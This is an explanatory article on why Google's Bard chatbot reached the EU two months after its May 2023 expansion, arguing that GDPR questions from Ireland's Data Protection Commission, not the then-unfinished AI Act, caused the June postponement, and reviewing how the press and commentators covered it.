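# The false claim that the EU's AI Act delayed Google Bard in 2023

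## Bard's launch and the two European laws

Bard was Google's rival to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in November 2022. Google opened Bard to users in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. On 10 May 2023, Google made Bard available in more than 180 countries and territories, but none were EU member states. It launched in the EU on 13 July. Some reporters and commentators blamed the delay on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

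The AI Act could not have barred Bard in 2023, because it was still a bill under negotiation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than a year after Bard had reached the EU. The documented obstacle arose under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. According to the *Annual Report 2023* (2024) of Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, Google planned to release Bard in the EU by mid-June 2023 but postponed it after the commission found information missing from the documents Google had sent.

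That record accounts for the weeks between mid-June and 13 July, but not for why Google left the EU out of the May expansion. Google gave no reason at the time, as TNW noted in *Google releases Bard to the world* (2023). The AI Act was still an unfinished bill in May, so it did not block Bard, though Google may have held the product back because it expected the law to pass.

### Three launch dates

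Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023 to people in the United States and the United Kingdom who signed up for access. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google vice presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) called it an "early experiment". Bard ran on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text that builds an answer word by word, choosing each from the words likely to come next. The first version used a lightweight form of LaMDA, a Google model. Hsiao and Collins conceded that such models absorb biases from their training material and produce false statements that sound confident. In their own demonstration, Bard got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong.

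On 10 May, at its I/O developer conference, Google dropped the waitlist and opened Bard to over 180 countries and territories, as Hsiao announced in *What's ahead for Bard* (2023). By then Bard ran on a more capable model, PaLM 2, and worked in Japanese and Korean as well as English. Hsiao promised more countries soon but did not mention the EU. Bard was also unavailable in Canada, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Bard waitlist is gone* (2023).

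On 13 July, 64 days later, Google extended Bard to Brazil and places "across Europe", as Krawczyk and Subramanya, who led Bard's product and engineering work, wrote in *Bard's latest update* (2023). They wrote that Google had consulted "experts, policymakers and privacy regulators" on the expansion. It covered all 27 EU member states, according to 9to5Google's *Google Bard now in Europe, supports 40+ languages, pinning chats, and more* (2023).

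### What the GDPR required of a chatbot

The GDPR is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). It has applied since 25 May 2018, almost five years before Bard first opened. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, and places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It also applies to controllers outside Europe that offer a service to people in the EU.

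A chatbot handles personal data at several points. Users type in details about themselves and people they know. The model's training text is likely to contain facts about people who have never used the product. The chatbot's answers can also make claims about real people, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, which is a problem for a system whose makers admit that it makes things up.

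Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Of the six it lists, a commercial chatbot could plausibly rely on three, which are the person's consent, a contract with the user, and the company's own "legitimate interests". A company can't rely on legitimate interests if the rights of the people concerned outweigh them, so it has to compare the two and be ready to defend its conclusion. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to tell people what it does with their data, on what legal basis and for how long. Article 13 covers data that people provide themselves, as in a conversation with Bard, while Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as web pages in a training set. Article 14 makes an exception where informing each person would take disproportionate effort.

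Article 35 of the EU's data protection regulation matters most for the events of June 2023. It requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, particularly processing that uses new technologies. This written analysis must describe the processing and its purposes, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out how the company will address them. In a statement quoted in Law Society Gazette's *DPC begins probe into Google AI system* (2024), the Irish regulator called a DPIA "of crucial importance" where the law requires one.

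The GDPR has no general requirement that a company get permission before launching a chatbot, and a company normally writes its DPIA without filing it anywhere. Under Article 36, however, a company must consult the regulator beforehand if its DPIA shows that the processing would be high-risk without measures to reduce the danger. The recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, narrow this to risks that the company cannot reduce by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost. The GDPR moved away from a 1995 directive that had generally required organisations to notify regulators of their data processing. Recital 89, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* reproduces beside the articles, criticises that duty for its administrative and financial burden.

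The British text of *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation* shows that the United Kingdom kept these articles when it left the EU and named its own Information Commissioner as the regulator. Bard had been running in the UK under those rules since 21 March, so rules of this kind did not by themselves keep a chatbot off the market.

Under the GDPR, a regulator can demand documents, order changes and ban a use of data. It can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. A company that learns shortly before a launch that the regulator considers its documentation inadequate therefore has good reason to wait, even without an order to do so.

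### Why the Irish regulator leads

Every EU country has its own data protection authority, so a company active in all 27 could in principle face questions from each of them. The GDPR avoids this by having a company deal mainly with a single lead authority if it has an establishment in the EU and processes personal data across borders, as the Data Protection Commission's *One Stop Shop (OSS)* explains. The lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its "main establishment". McDonagh's *European Data Protection Board clarifies the one-stop-shop test* quotes the legal definition of that term: the place of the company's central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices makes the decisions about personal data and has the power to carry them out.

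Google has its European headquarters in Dublin, so its lead authority is the Data Protection Commission (DPC), the independent body that supervises the GDPR in Ireland, as the DPC's *Who we are* explains. In September 2024, the DPC opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2 and addressed it to the subsidiary Google Ireland Limited, according to DataGuidance's *Ireland*. Under this arrangement, questions from one regulator could delay Bard's launch across the EU.

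### The AI Act's path from bill to law

An EU regulation takes a long time to become binding. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each settle a position on it. The three institutions then negotiate a common version in meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both adopt it. The law enters into force after it is published in the EU's Official Journal, though it may set later dates for its duties to apply.

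The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Council settled its position in December 2022, according to Gibson Dunn's *European Parliament Adopts Its Negotiating Position on the EU AI Act* (2023). The law firm says the Council's approach would have left general-purpose AI, which includes models like Bard's, for later rules. Parliament wanted to cover it in the Act itself and was still working out how when Google held its May conference.

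On 11 May 2023, the day after Bard's expansion, two parliamentary committees approved a draft of Parliament's position by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The draft would have required makers of large general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks and to register in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have had to publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release called the text a "draft negotiating mandate", which the full Parliament still had to endorse before talks with the Council could start. DW's *EU lawmakers take first steps toward tougher AI rules* (2023) reported that day that the bill had "a long road ahead".

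The full Parliament voted on 14 June, by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions. This vote is the one most easily mistaken for the passage of the law, and it took place around the week Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU. The headline of SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reads as if the law had passed, although the article's first sentence correctly refers to a negotiating position. Members had approved Parliament's "preferred version", as Meyer put it in *Europe’s A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (2023), and the trilogues began that evening. The vote imposed no obligations on anyone, and Gibson Dunn told its clients a week later that the Act would become applicable in late 2025 "at the earliest".

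Bard opened in the EU on 13 July, when those talks were a month old. The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). The presidents of Parliament and Council signed the final text on 13 June 2024 and the Official Journal carried it on 12 July, by the record in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Even then most of its duties lay in the future. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes account of amendments made in 2026, gives these dates:

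| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, duties on staff training in AI, and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
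| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The dates that matter for a product like Bard are August 2025 and August 2026. Since August 2025, the provider of a general-purpose model has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can now request information and access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Act therefore gave the Commission no way to take a general-purpose model off the EU market until three years after Bard's European launch. The rule aimed most directly at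 chatbots, which requires them to tell users they are dealing with a machine, also took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The 2026 amendments do not change this chronology. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal changes to the Act. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due from August 2026, and added the two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. It also restated that the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, apart from two articles, one on using sensitive data to detect bias and one on supervised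 testing schemes. A company that brings a new chatbot to the EU today has to satisfy both laws, but in the summer of 2023 Google had to satisfy only the GDPR.

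## The case for blaming the AI Act

People who blamed the AI Act for Bard's absence from the EU made one of three claims, often without saying which. Some meant that the Act legally barred Bard. Others meant that Google held Bard back because it expected the Act to pass. Still others meant that Google did so to pressure the lawmakers writing the Act.

The legal claim is false, because in 2023 the Act was still a bill and imposed no duties on anyone. The dates alone don't rule out the other two claims, since a company can react to a proposed law or try to change it. But both are guesses about Google's motives, and the people who made them in May 2023 had very little evidence.

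### What Google told the public

A Google support page listed the countries where Bard worked, and reporters saw that none were in the EU. Google wrote there that it would add more places "in a way that is consistent with local regulations and our AI principles". Those principles are Google's published limits on its own work, such as a ban on weapons work. Schoon (2023), in *Google Bard isn’t available in any European Union countries and Canada*, read the mention of local regulations as a sly hint.

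Google gave few further details when reporters asked. Android Authority's *Why isn't Bard available in Canada or the EU?* (2023) quotes an emailed reply from a spokesperson, who said that Google had not finalised its timeline and would continue to be "a helpful and engaged partner to regulators". Two days later, The Star's *Google's ChatGPT rival Bard launched in 180 countries* (2023) reported, without naming a law, that Google was checking whether Bard was compatible with the EU's "legal framework".

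This wording is weak evidence that Google meant rules that already existed. The AI Act was still being negotiated, so a product could not yet be consistent with it and nobody was enforcing it, whereas privacy authorities were already investigating chatbots. But companies use such phrases loosely, and a press office could have written the same sentences about either the AI Act or privacy law.

### Waiting for the Act

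On 11 May, the day after Google's announcement, TNW wrote that "in all likelihood" Google was waiting for the EU to finalise the AI Act. Its evidence was that two parliamentary committees had approved their draft that day and the full Parliament was due to vote on 14 June. Just before this, TNW had offered another explanation, that Google was wary after seeing how EU countries had reacted to ChatGPT.

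A week after the conference, Tom's Guide's *451 million people can’t use Google Bard* called it "highly likely" that Google was watching the Act's progress before launching. It added that Nicolas Moës, director of European AI governance at the think tank The Future Society, had "confirmed as much" to the technology magazine Wired. Moës had not confirmed this. The quotation that follows begins "[It's possible]" and concerns a different theory, that Google was trying to influence the vote.

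A better argument for the waiting theory is that the committees' draft contained duties aimed at models like Bard's, and a company might well delay a product rather than launch it and rebuild it soon afterwards. According to the European Parliament, besides the duties on risk and copyright, makers of generative models would have had to disclose that AI had produced the content and design their models so as not to generate illegal material. These demands were also new. Brando Benifei, one of the two members steering the bill through Parliament, said in a debate on 13 June that the text had previously left out systems like ChatGPT (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023).

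EU officials also wanted companies to act before the law required them to. In the same debate, European Commissioner Thierry Breton promoted an "AI Pact" to help companies prepare for the Act. Benifei supported it, but not as a substitute for binding rules. So it was reasonable to think that an unfinished law could affect a company's plans, although neither speaker asked companies to keep products off the market.

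Google also withheld Bard from Canada, which could support blaming the AI Act but fits a worry about privacy law just as well. Android Authority pointed out that Canada had its own AI bill, with penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue. But Canada was also among the countries looking into ChatGPT over privacy, as PC Gamer's *Google won't tell anyone why its withholding Bard AI from the EU* noted.

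The main problem with the waiting theory is that Google would have had to stay out of the EU for years. Tom's Guide said the Act had been "greenlit" and that its adoption was tentatively scheduled for June, and PC Gamer described it as "set to pass in mid June". On that timetable, Google needed to hold Bard back for only about a month to see the finished law. But the June vote settled only Parliament's negotiating position, and Breton told members the day before it that the Act would not take effect until 2026. Google planned to launch in the week of the vote, and when it did launch in July, the negotiators had not agreed on a text.

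This objection does not rule out a weaker version of the claim, that Google may have wanted to see what Parliament would demand before it committed to a date. A launch planned for the week of the vote is consistent with that. But neither TNW nor Tom's Guide cited a document or anyone at Google to support the idea. OpenAI was offering ChatGPT in the EU at the time, so the prospect of the Act was evidently not enough to keep every chatbot out.

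### Withholding Bard as pressure

The theory that Google was using Bard as leverage came from a Wired article. Moës told the magazine it was possible that Google wanted to "send a message" to members of the European Parliament "just before the AI Act is approved", so that they would "think twice before trying to govern foundation models", the large general-purpose models that products like Bard run on.

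This argument has some merit. The committees had just added rules for those models, the full Parliament was about to vote, and roughly 450 million people were missing a tool that people in Britain could use. Moës also pointed out that Meta had kept its own chatbot, BlenderBot, out of the EU, as PC Gamer reported. But a company might also withhold a product simply out of caution. The Decoder's *Google lets OpenAI sort out chatbot privacy in Europe* gives another example from Meta, the Quest 2 virtual-reality headset. Meta released it internationally in October 2020 but did not officially launch it in Germany until late 2022, after a dispute with the German competition authority over combining headset data with social media data. A conflict with an existing regulator caused that long absence, so no theory about lobbying is needed to explain it.

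Wired's interviewees had raised several possibilities, and other outlets repeated different parts of what they said. PC Gamer kept Moës's hedge and also quoted Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, who questioned whether data sets gathered by "indiscriminate scraping" had a sufficient legal basis under the GDPR. Tom's Guide quoted Moës but not Leufer, and added only one sentence of its own about the GDPR.

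Techzine's *Why isn’t Bard coming to Europe (yet)?* dropped most of the hedging and concluded that Google seemed to be trying to sway the law by keeping "a useful tool" from people in the EU. It did not name Moës. It summed up Google's supposed message as a demand to be allowed to deploy AI "without strict privacy laws, or else", but the EU's strict privacy law, the GDPR, was already in force and not up for a vote. Unlike other outlets, Techzine also reported that experts had told Wired that Google might fear the consequences of Bard's errors, such as false statements about the war in Ukraine.

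The European Conservative, a conservative magazine, credited Leufer with the view that the GDPR and the pending AI Act might each have influenced Google, though the remark it quoted was only about the GDPR. It also called Bard's absence a "mysterious ban", although the decision had been Google's.

The strongest evidence against the pressure theory is in the same article. Benifei, one of the two members in charge of the bill, told Wired he was uncertain why Google had withheld Bard. Withholding Bard could put pressure on lawmakers only if they understood what Google wanted, and Google's public statements in May did not connect Bard with the bill. Google could have made the connection in private, but none of these outlets reported that it did.

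Lawmakers expected lobbying. In the June debate, Benifei said that Parliament would not let large companies or governments persuade it to weaken the rules, and Breton said that the EU would accept no interference from private interests. Neither mentioned Google or Bard, and both warnings would apply to any company with a stake in the bill.

Google's launch plans are also hard to reconcile with a pressure campaign. It planned to launch Bard in the EU in the week of the vote, which would have given up its leverage just as members were deciding. A defender of the theory could answer that the result was already certain, since the committees had backed the draft by a huge majority. In that case, the obvious target for pressure was the negotiation over the final text, but Google released Bard in the EU a month into those talks, with most of the bargaining still to come.

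### The outlets that named the GDPR

Other reporters suspected the privacy law from the start. On 11 May Schoon wrote on 9to5Google that it seemed "reasonable to believe that it's related to GDPR". Italy's data protection authority had recently forced ChatGPT offline for a time, over concerns about its compliance with the same law.

The Decoder made the fullest case. European privacy authorities were asking whether chatbots' training data, user inputs and outputs complied with the GDPR. German state authorities had opened proceedings against OpenAI in mid-April. Dieter Kugelmann, who led their AI task force, told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that using personal data to train AI required a legal basis. The Decoder suggested that Google might be letting OpenAI resolve the legal uncertainty first, at the risk of losing more users to ChatGPT. It argued that Google had more to lose because it holds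 a lot of personal data from its other services and could link that data to Bard.

ChatGPT's availability in the EU is weaker evidence against the GDPR explanation than against the AI Act explanation. Only weeks before, Google had seen a regulator use the GDPR to interrupt its main rival's service, ChatGPT, in a large EU country. Nobody could have done the same under the AI Act, which was still pending.

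But some of the evidence for the GDPR explanation was poor. The German site WinFuture had asked Bard why it was unavailable in the EU, and its reply cited the GDPR. Schoon reported this but warned that a language model can't provide answers beyond public knowledge. Neowin's *Google Bard AI chatbot is not available in the European Union* also put the question to Bard. Android Central's *Google Bard expansion still leaves out plenty of people* credited WinFuture for the GDPR explanation, then stated, without citing any finding by a regulator, that Google was "simply unable to adhere to the rules". These outlets had picked the law that would matter in June, but in May they were guessing at Google's motives, as TNW was.

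### Mistaking the bill for a law

The AI Act was an easy guess because news of Bard's absence from the EU twice came a day before a parliamentary vote on the Act. Parliamentary committees voted the day after Google's May announcement. Politico broke the story of the June postponement on 13 June, according to Silicon Republic, and the full Parliament voted the next day.

Parliament's wording added to the confusion. The minutes of the June vote, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023), mark the Commission's proposal and the amendments to it as "Approved". Only a second entry shows that Parliament then sent the bill back to committee for negotiation.

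By then there was a named regulator and a stated reason for the delay, but some coverage still conflated the two laws. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Bard Paused in the EU. What’s Behind the Delay?* begins correctly, with the Irish regulator's complaint that Google had supplied too little information about privacy. It then describes the AI Act, in the present tense, as a law that "requires AI systems like Google's Bard" to meet transparency rules. It reports that MEPs had "adopted" the Act, and in the next sentence that negotiations on its final form were about to start.

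Search Engine Journal linked Bard to the AI Act in a sentence advising technology companies to pay close attention to "these evolving regulations", "as demonstrated by Google's Bard". The regulator's questions about Bard concerned a law that had applied since 2018, so the case demonstrated nothing about the AI Act. Search Engine Journal never wrote that the Act had barred Bard, and it called the legislation "proposed" at one point. But the headline, the list of duties and the lesson about Bard could easily lead a reader to believe that it had.

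Distinguishing the GDPR from the AI Act was not difficult. In the same week, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chatbot is banned where I live* attributed the postponement to the Irish regulator's questions under the GDPR and said Google had had since 2018 to get used to those rules. It discussed the AI Act separately, saying it would take "many months" to become enforceable. Its headline still used the word "banned", although Google itself had postponed the launch.

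## What the Irish regulator's record shows

The DPC gave three accounts of the postponement. Deputy commissioner Graham Doyle spoke to reporters on 13 June 2023 and again when Bard launched a month later, and the commission described it in its annual report for 2023. According to all three, Google planned a June launch and put it off after the DPC raised questions about data protection. The accounts differ on whether Google had sent any documents by then.

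### From notice to postponement

Google told the Data Protection Commission in late May that it would release Bard in the EU by mid-June, according to the commission's annual report. That left the regulator two or three weeks to examine a new kind of product.

On Tuesday 13 June, Doyle said that Google had "recently" announced its intention to launch that week, Silicon Republic reported. The DPC had not received a detailed briefing, any supporting documents or a DPIA, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. According to the website Trplane, the DPC had urgently asked Google for this material and raised other questions, and the launch would not go ahead on schedule. The same afternoon, Clark (2023) reported in *Google delays Bard AI tool rollout in EU*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that Google had paused the launch.

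Google replied that it had announced in May its plan to make Bard more widely available, "including in the European Union", according to Windows Report's *The European launch of Google’s AI chatbot, Bard, has been postponed*. The May announcement had not named the EU. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Google also said it had been in touch with regulators about privacy. This doesn't contradict Doyle, since Google could have talked to regulators without sending the DPC a risk assessment.

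The annual report gives a slightly different order of events. In it, the DPC wrote that it reviewed "the documentation provided" and told Google it had observations on the extent of Google's assessments and on missing information. Google then delayed the release to act on this first feedback. But in June, Doyle had said the DPC had seen no documents.

Doyle's statement that the DPC "had not had" the papers could mean only that it lacked them when Google gave notice in May. Clark took it to mean that Google still had not supplied a DPIA on 13 June.

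Most likely, Google gave notice with few or no supporting documents, the DPC asked for the missing ones, and Google gave up the June date while those requests were outstanding. Google then probably sent the documents, the DPC found them inadequate, and Google spent the remaining weeks making changes. On this reading, the annual report describes two stages as one. If the documents had reached the DPC before 13 June, the cause of the delay would be much the same, except that the DPC would have had an inadequate assessment instead of none.

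The correspondence would settle the point, but the DPC's regulatory work is exempt from Irish freedom of information requests, according to its annual report.

### A pause, not a ban

Some outlets described the postponement as an act of the regulator. Cryptoeazy's headline was *Irish data watchdog blocks Google from launching Bard in the EU* (2023). Coinspeaker's *Google Postpones Launch of Bard Chatbot in EU Over Privacy Concerns* attributed the delay to a "ban", and Engadget's *Google forced to delay Bard AI's EU launch over privacy concerns* said the DPC had forced Google to delay the launch.

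The DPC did not claim to have banned Bard, and neither of its accounts of the delay mentions an order. In July, Doyle said that the DPC had sent Google "a detailed set of questions" and that "Google paused the launch", The Irish Times reported. In its annual report, the DPC wrote that Google delayed the release "following consultation".

The DPC handled the social network X differently in 2024. It filed an urgent High Court application to make X suspend or restrict its processing of personal data in users' public posts, according to ABC News' *Google's AI model faces European Union scrutiny from privacy watchdog*. "Forced" is still a fairer word for Bard than "blocks" or "ban", because Google would have risked an order by launching without answering the DPC's questions.

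The DPC routinely holds talks of this kind before a launch. In 2023 it wrote to the other European data protection authorities about 100 times to tell them about forthcoming internet products and ask for their concerns. These products included Bard and Meta's social network Threads.

Google gave the DPC less notice than some companies did for later launches. OpenAI told the DPC in February 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a restaurant table, and launched it in the EU that July, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Before the launch, the DPC reviewed OpenAI's DPIA, asked for a demonstration of the system's safeguards and recommended clearer notices. Even the online marketplace Etsy, which wanted a chatbot only to answer customers' common questions, began talks with the DPC in March 2025 and launched in September. Companies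 knew more by then about what the DPC expected, so the comparison is a little unfair to Google. But it suggests that two or three weeks was never likely to be enough for a general-purpose chatbot.

### What Google changed

The DPC listed four changes that Google made before launching on 13 July:

- notices inside Bard that appeared where they were relevant
- an updated privacy notice
- a more prominent warning
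- more educational material about Bard and the technology behind it

Doyle also mentioned changes to users' controls. According to The Irish Times, users could now refuse to let Google review their conversations, which it did to improve Bard. The law firm Akin Gump also told clients in *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) that users could opt out of certain uses of their data, and it attributed the delay to questions about the GDPR.

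None of these changes concerned the AI Act. Most of them help Google meet the GDPR's transparency rules, and the DPC mentioned only the GDPR when it explained what it had asked of Google.

Google also agreed to review Bard and report to the DPC after the chatbot had been running in the EU for three months, which would have been in mid-October 2023. It promised to revisit its risk assessments and supply updated documents. The DPC later recommended further changes to the information Google gave users and to how long it kept their data. In its annual report, the DPC said it was still working through "voluminous and evolving documentation" on Bard, whereas in June documents had been missing.

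The launch therefore did not mean that the DPC had approved Bard. In a later case, after long talks about Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI, the regulator wrote that, "as with all its engagements", it had not approved the practice or found it compliant.

### The inquiry into PaLM 2

The changes of July 2023 mainly helped people who used Bard and did little for people whose details might be in the text Google used to train the model. On 12 September 2024, fourteen months after the EU launch, the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into the development of PaLM 2, the model behind Bard.

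The inquiry concerns whether Google had to carry out a DPIA before it used the personal data of people in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) to develop PaLM 2, and whether it met that obligation. The inquiry is separate from the June postponement of Bard's launch, but in both cases the DPC asked about a DPIA. Opening an inquiry is not a finding that Google broke the law. Fortune (2024) reported that Google said it took its GDPR obligations seriously and would "work constructively" with the DPC. A second article in Fortune (2024) reported that Google had by then replaced PaLM 2 with its Gemini models.

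The Data Protection Commission (DPC) inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 appears to be still open. The DPC issued ten final decisions in 2025, none about Google, and ended the year with 87 inquiries open. In September 2026, it fined Google €403 million, but for its handling of location data (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It had three other inquiries into Google open at the time, according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026), and the PaLM 2 inquiry is probably one of them.

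### What the dates can explain

People in the EU waited 64 days for Bard after Google's expansion of 10 May. About 34 of those days passed before the planned mid-June launch, and about 30 after it. The DPC's questions explain the second period but cannot explain why Google left the EU out on 10 May, because Google did not tell the DPC of its launch plans until late May.

Neowin missed this distinction when it reported the June postponement. It wrote that Google had left the EU out in May because of privacy concerns and had now delayed the launch over "those same concerns". The DPC's statement supports only the claim about the June delay.

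Privacy is nevertheless a plausible motive for the May exclusion. Italy's data protection authority had temporarily banned ChatGPT that spring over breaches of privacy law and given OpenAI a list of demands, according to ABC News. Google may also not have been ready. If it had no DPIA to show the DPC when it gave notice in late May, it may well have had none on 10 May. Both explanations are inferences that neither Google nor the DPC has confirmed.

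The dates fit the AI Act explanation less well. The full Parliament had not yet voted on its position when Google told the DPC in late May that it would launch within weeks, so Google was not waiting for that vote before setting a date. It could have been waiting for the committees' draft of 11 May, but that draft added duties for makers of large models, which would have given a company that feared the bill more reason to stay away.

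### What the list of countries can explain

If one of the two European laws kept Bard out, Google's list of countries should roughly follow that law's reach. It doesn't follow either one closely:

| Place | Privacy law in 2023 | Within the AI Act's planned reach | Bard available from 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU member states | GDPR | Yes | No |
| Åland (Finland) | GDPR | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Near-copy of the GDPR | No | Yes |
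| Canada | Its own law | No | No |
| Brazil | Its own law | No | No |

Google also held Bard back from Canada and Brazil, so it had reasons that did not depend on EU law. Those reasons could still have involved privacy, because both countries have privacy laws. Language doesn't explain which countries Google left out, since English is widely spoken in Ireland and Canada.

On 13 July, Google launched Bard in the EU and Brazil and extended it to more than 40 languages. Google may have preferred to open several remaining markets together, which could help explain that particular date, though the DPC's questions had already ruled out a June launch in the EU.

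The United Kingdom is the hardest case to explain if the GDPR caused the delay, because Bard was available there in May 2023 under nearly identical privacy rules. The UK was also outside the AI Act's planned reach, so comparing it with the EU seems to support the claim that the AI Act was the cause.

But the two launches differed in timing as well as in law. Google opened Bard in Britain on 21 March, before Italy acted against ChatGPT at the end of that month. In May, Google could quietly leave the EU off a new list of countries, but pulling Bard from Britain would have taken it away from people already using it.

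Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023) did not put its questions to Google in writing until 15 June, two days after Doyle's first statement, when Bard had been running in the UK for almost three months. The letter followed "recent discussions" about Google's generative AI services. In it, the ICO asked for any DPIAs on Bard or PaLM 2 and gave Google until 6 July to reply.

The ICO has published the letter with some passages blacked out. In it, the regulator asked Google where the personal data used to train PaLM 2 came from, including whether any came from Google's other services. It also asked how Google filtered personal data out of Bard's answers, what it did about inaccurate training data, and how likely children were to use the chatbot. Where Google relied on its "legitimate interests", the ICO wanted to see how it had weighed them against people's rights. If Google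 did not answer, the ICO could issue a formal notice that it would be an offence to ignore.

The published text contains no request for Google to take Bard offline. Two regulators with nearly identical laws asked for the same kind of document in the same week, yet Bard stayed available in Britain and unavailable in the EU. The difference was that the DPC had asked before the launch. The British case is therefore much weaker evidence against the GDPR explanation of the June postponement, but the timing of the DPC's request doesn't explain why Google excluded the EU in May.

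Google's May list included Åland, an autonomous region of Finland where the GDPR applies, along with some Norwegian territories. This suggests that the list's exact contents are weak evidence of Google's reasons. Google may have started from a standard list with separate entries for such places, and removed the EU's member states without checking every territory attached to them. A list made that way would show that Google meant to leave out the EU, but not which law it had in mind.

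## How the delay was used in arguments about regulation

Bard's absence from the EU became an example in a wider argument about whether Europe regulates technology too much. Most opinion writers who cited it blamed the GDPR or EU regulation in general. Few blamed the AI Act, and prominent critics of the Act attacked it without mentioning Bard.

### Writers who brought in the AI Act

The European Conservative came closest to using Bard's delay as an argument against the AI Act. Its May 2023 article opened with fears that "onerous EU privacy regulations" could keep AI products out of Europe, then turned to the AI Act, and finally repeated an unattributed accusation that Brussels was trying to "suck the life out of the AI revolution through overregulation". The magazine stated as fact that Google was being cautious about the Act, which Google had not said, and based its warning about overregulation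 on a decision it had itself called a mystery.

Some outlets still linked the delay to the AI Act even after the DPC gave its reasons in June. The technology site Basic Tutorials reported that the DPC lacked a privacy assessment for Bard, but then wrote that Google "is believed to be waiting" for the negotiations on the AI Act, although Google had planned to launch Bard before the negotiations were due to finish. Search Engine Journal made a similar mistake by citing Bard as a reason for companies to watch the Act.

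### Writers who blamed the GDPR

The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank in Washington, used Bard's delay to argue against "static regulation", meaning rules that can't adapt as fast as technology changes. It argued that the people who wrote existing rules had not foreseen generative AI, and that those rules might now be keeping people from products they wanted. It added that many American companies had each spent over $10 million on complying with the GDPR, while others had left the European market. It also saw a conflict between collecting less data, which protects privacy, and using more inclusive data sets, which can make a model less biased. It concluded that American lawmakers should study Europe's experience before writing their own privacy or AI rules.

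Cato correctly attributed the delay to the GDPR, and its general point does not depend on the AI Act. But Bard is a weak example of a product that old rules can't accommodate. The DPC wanted a risk assessment and clearer information, which a company can supply for almost any product, and Google launched Bard in the EU a month later without any change in the law.

Cato's objection is stronger against the rules on training data. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, wrote in late 2024 that the legal basis for training language models on Europeans' data was still unclear. It also attributed Bard's postponement to the DPC's privacy concerns, and treated the AI Act separately as a possible future barrier.

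In a June 2023 opinion piece for Tom's Guide, Christoph Schwaiger drew the opposite lesson from the same facts. He lived in the EU and wanted to use Bard, but he sided with the DPC. He argued that pressure from European regulators could benefit everyone, because OpenAI had introduced new data controls for ChatGPT users worldwide after Italy's complaint. He added that American users might gain too, once companies found it wasn't worth building a separate system without the European protections for everyone else.

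Schwaiger called the DPC's intervention "rather rare" and pointed out that Ireland wants to keep the European headquarters of Apple, Meta and Google. He also gave Google credit for talking to the DPC instead of rushing Bard out. His description of a regulator that isn't zealous is hard to reconcile with Cato's portrayal of Europe as heavy-handed, although one columnist's view of the DPC doesn't establish how strict the GDPR is.

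### Writers who blamed Europe in general

On 22 June, the blogger Donald Clark asked in *High-horses are all very well* (2023) whether Bard's absence was a "new Digital Divide". He mentioned neither the DPC nor the AI Act, although the DPC had given its reasons nine days earlier. He complained about cumbersome EU legislation, Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and a European preference for ethics over engineering. He expected companies without the new tools to become less productive, and investors to avoid a place where regulators might ban a service overnight.

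Clark supported this with figures from the Financial Times. In 2008 the EU economy was worth $16.2 trillion and the American one $14.7 trillion, but by 2022 the United States had reached $25 trillion while the EU and UK together had reached $19.8 trillion. Those figures are weak evidence about the effects of AI or data laws, because ten of the fourteen years had passed before the GDPR applied. The divide in access to Bard ended three weeks after his post. His worry about investment could still be right, but he would need evidence about investment to support it.

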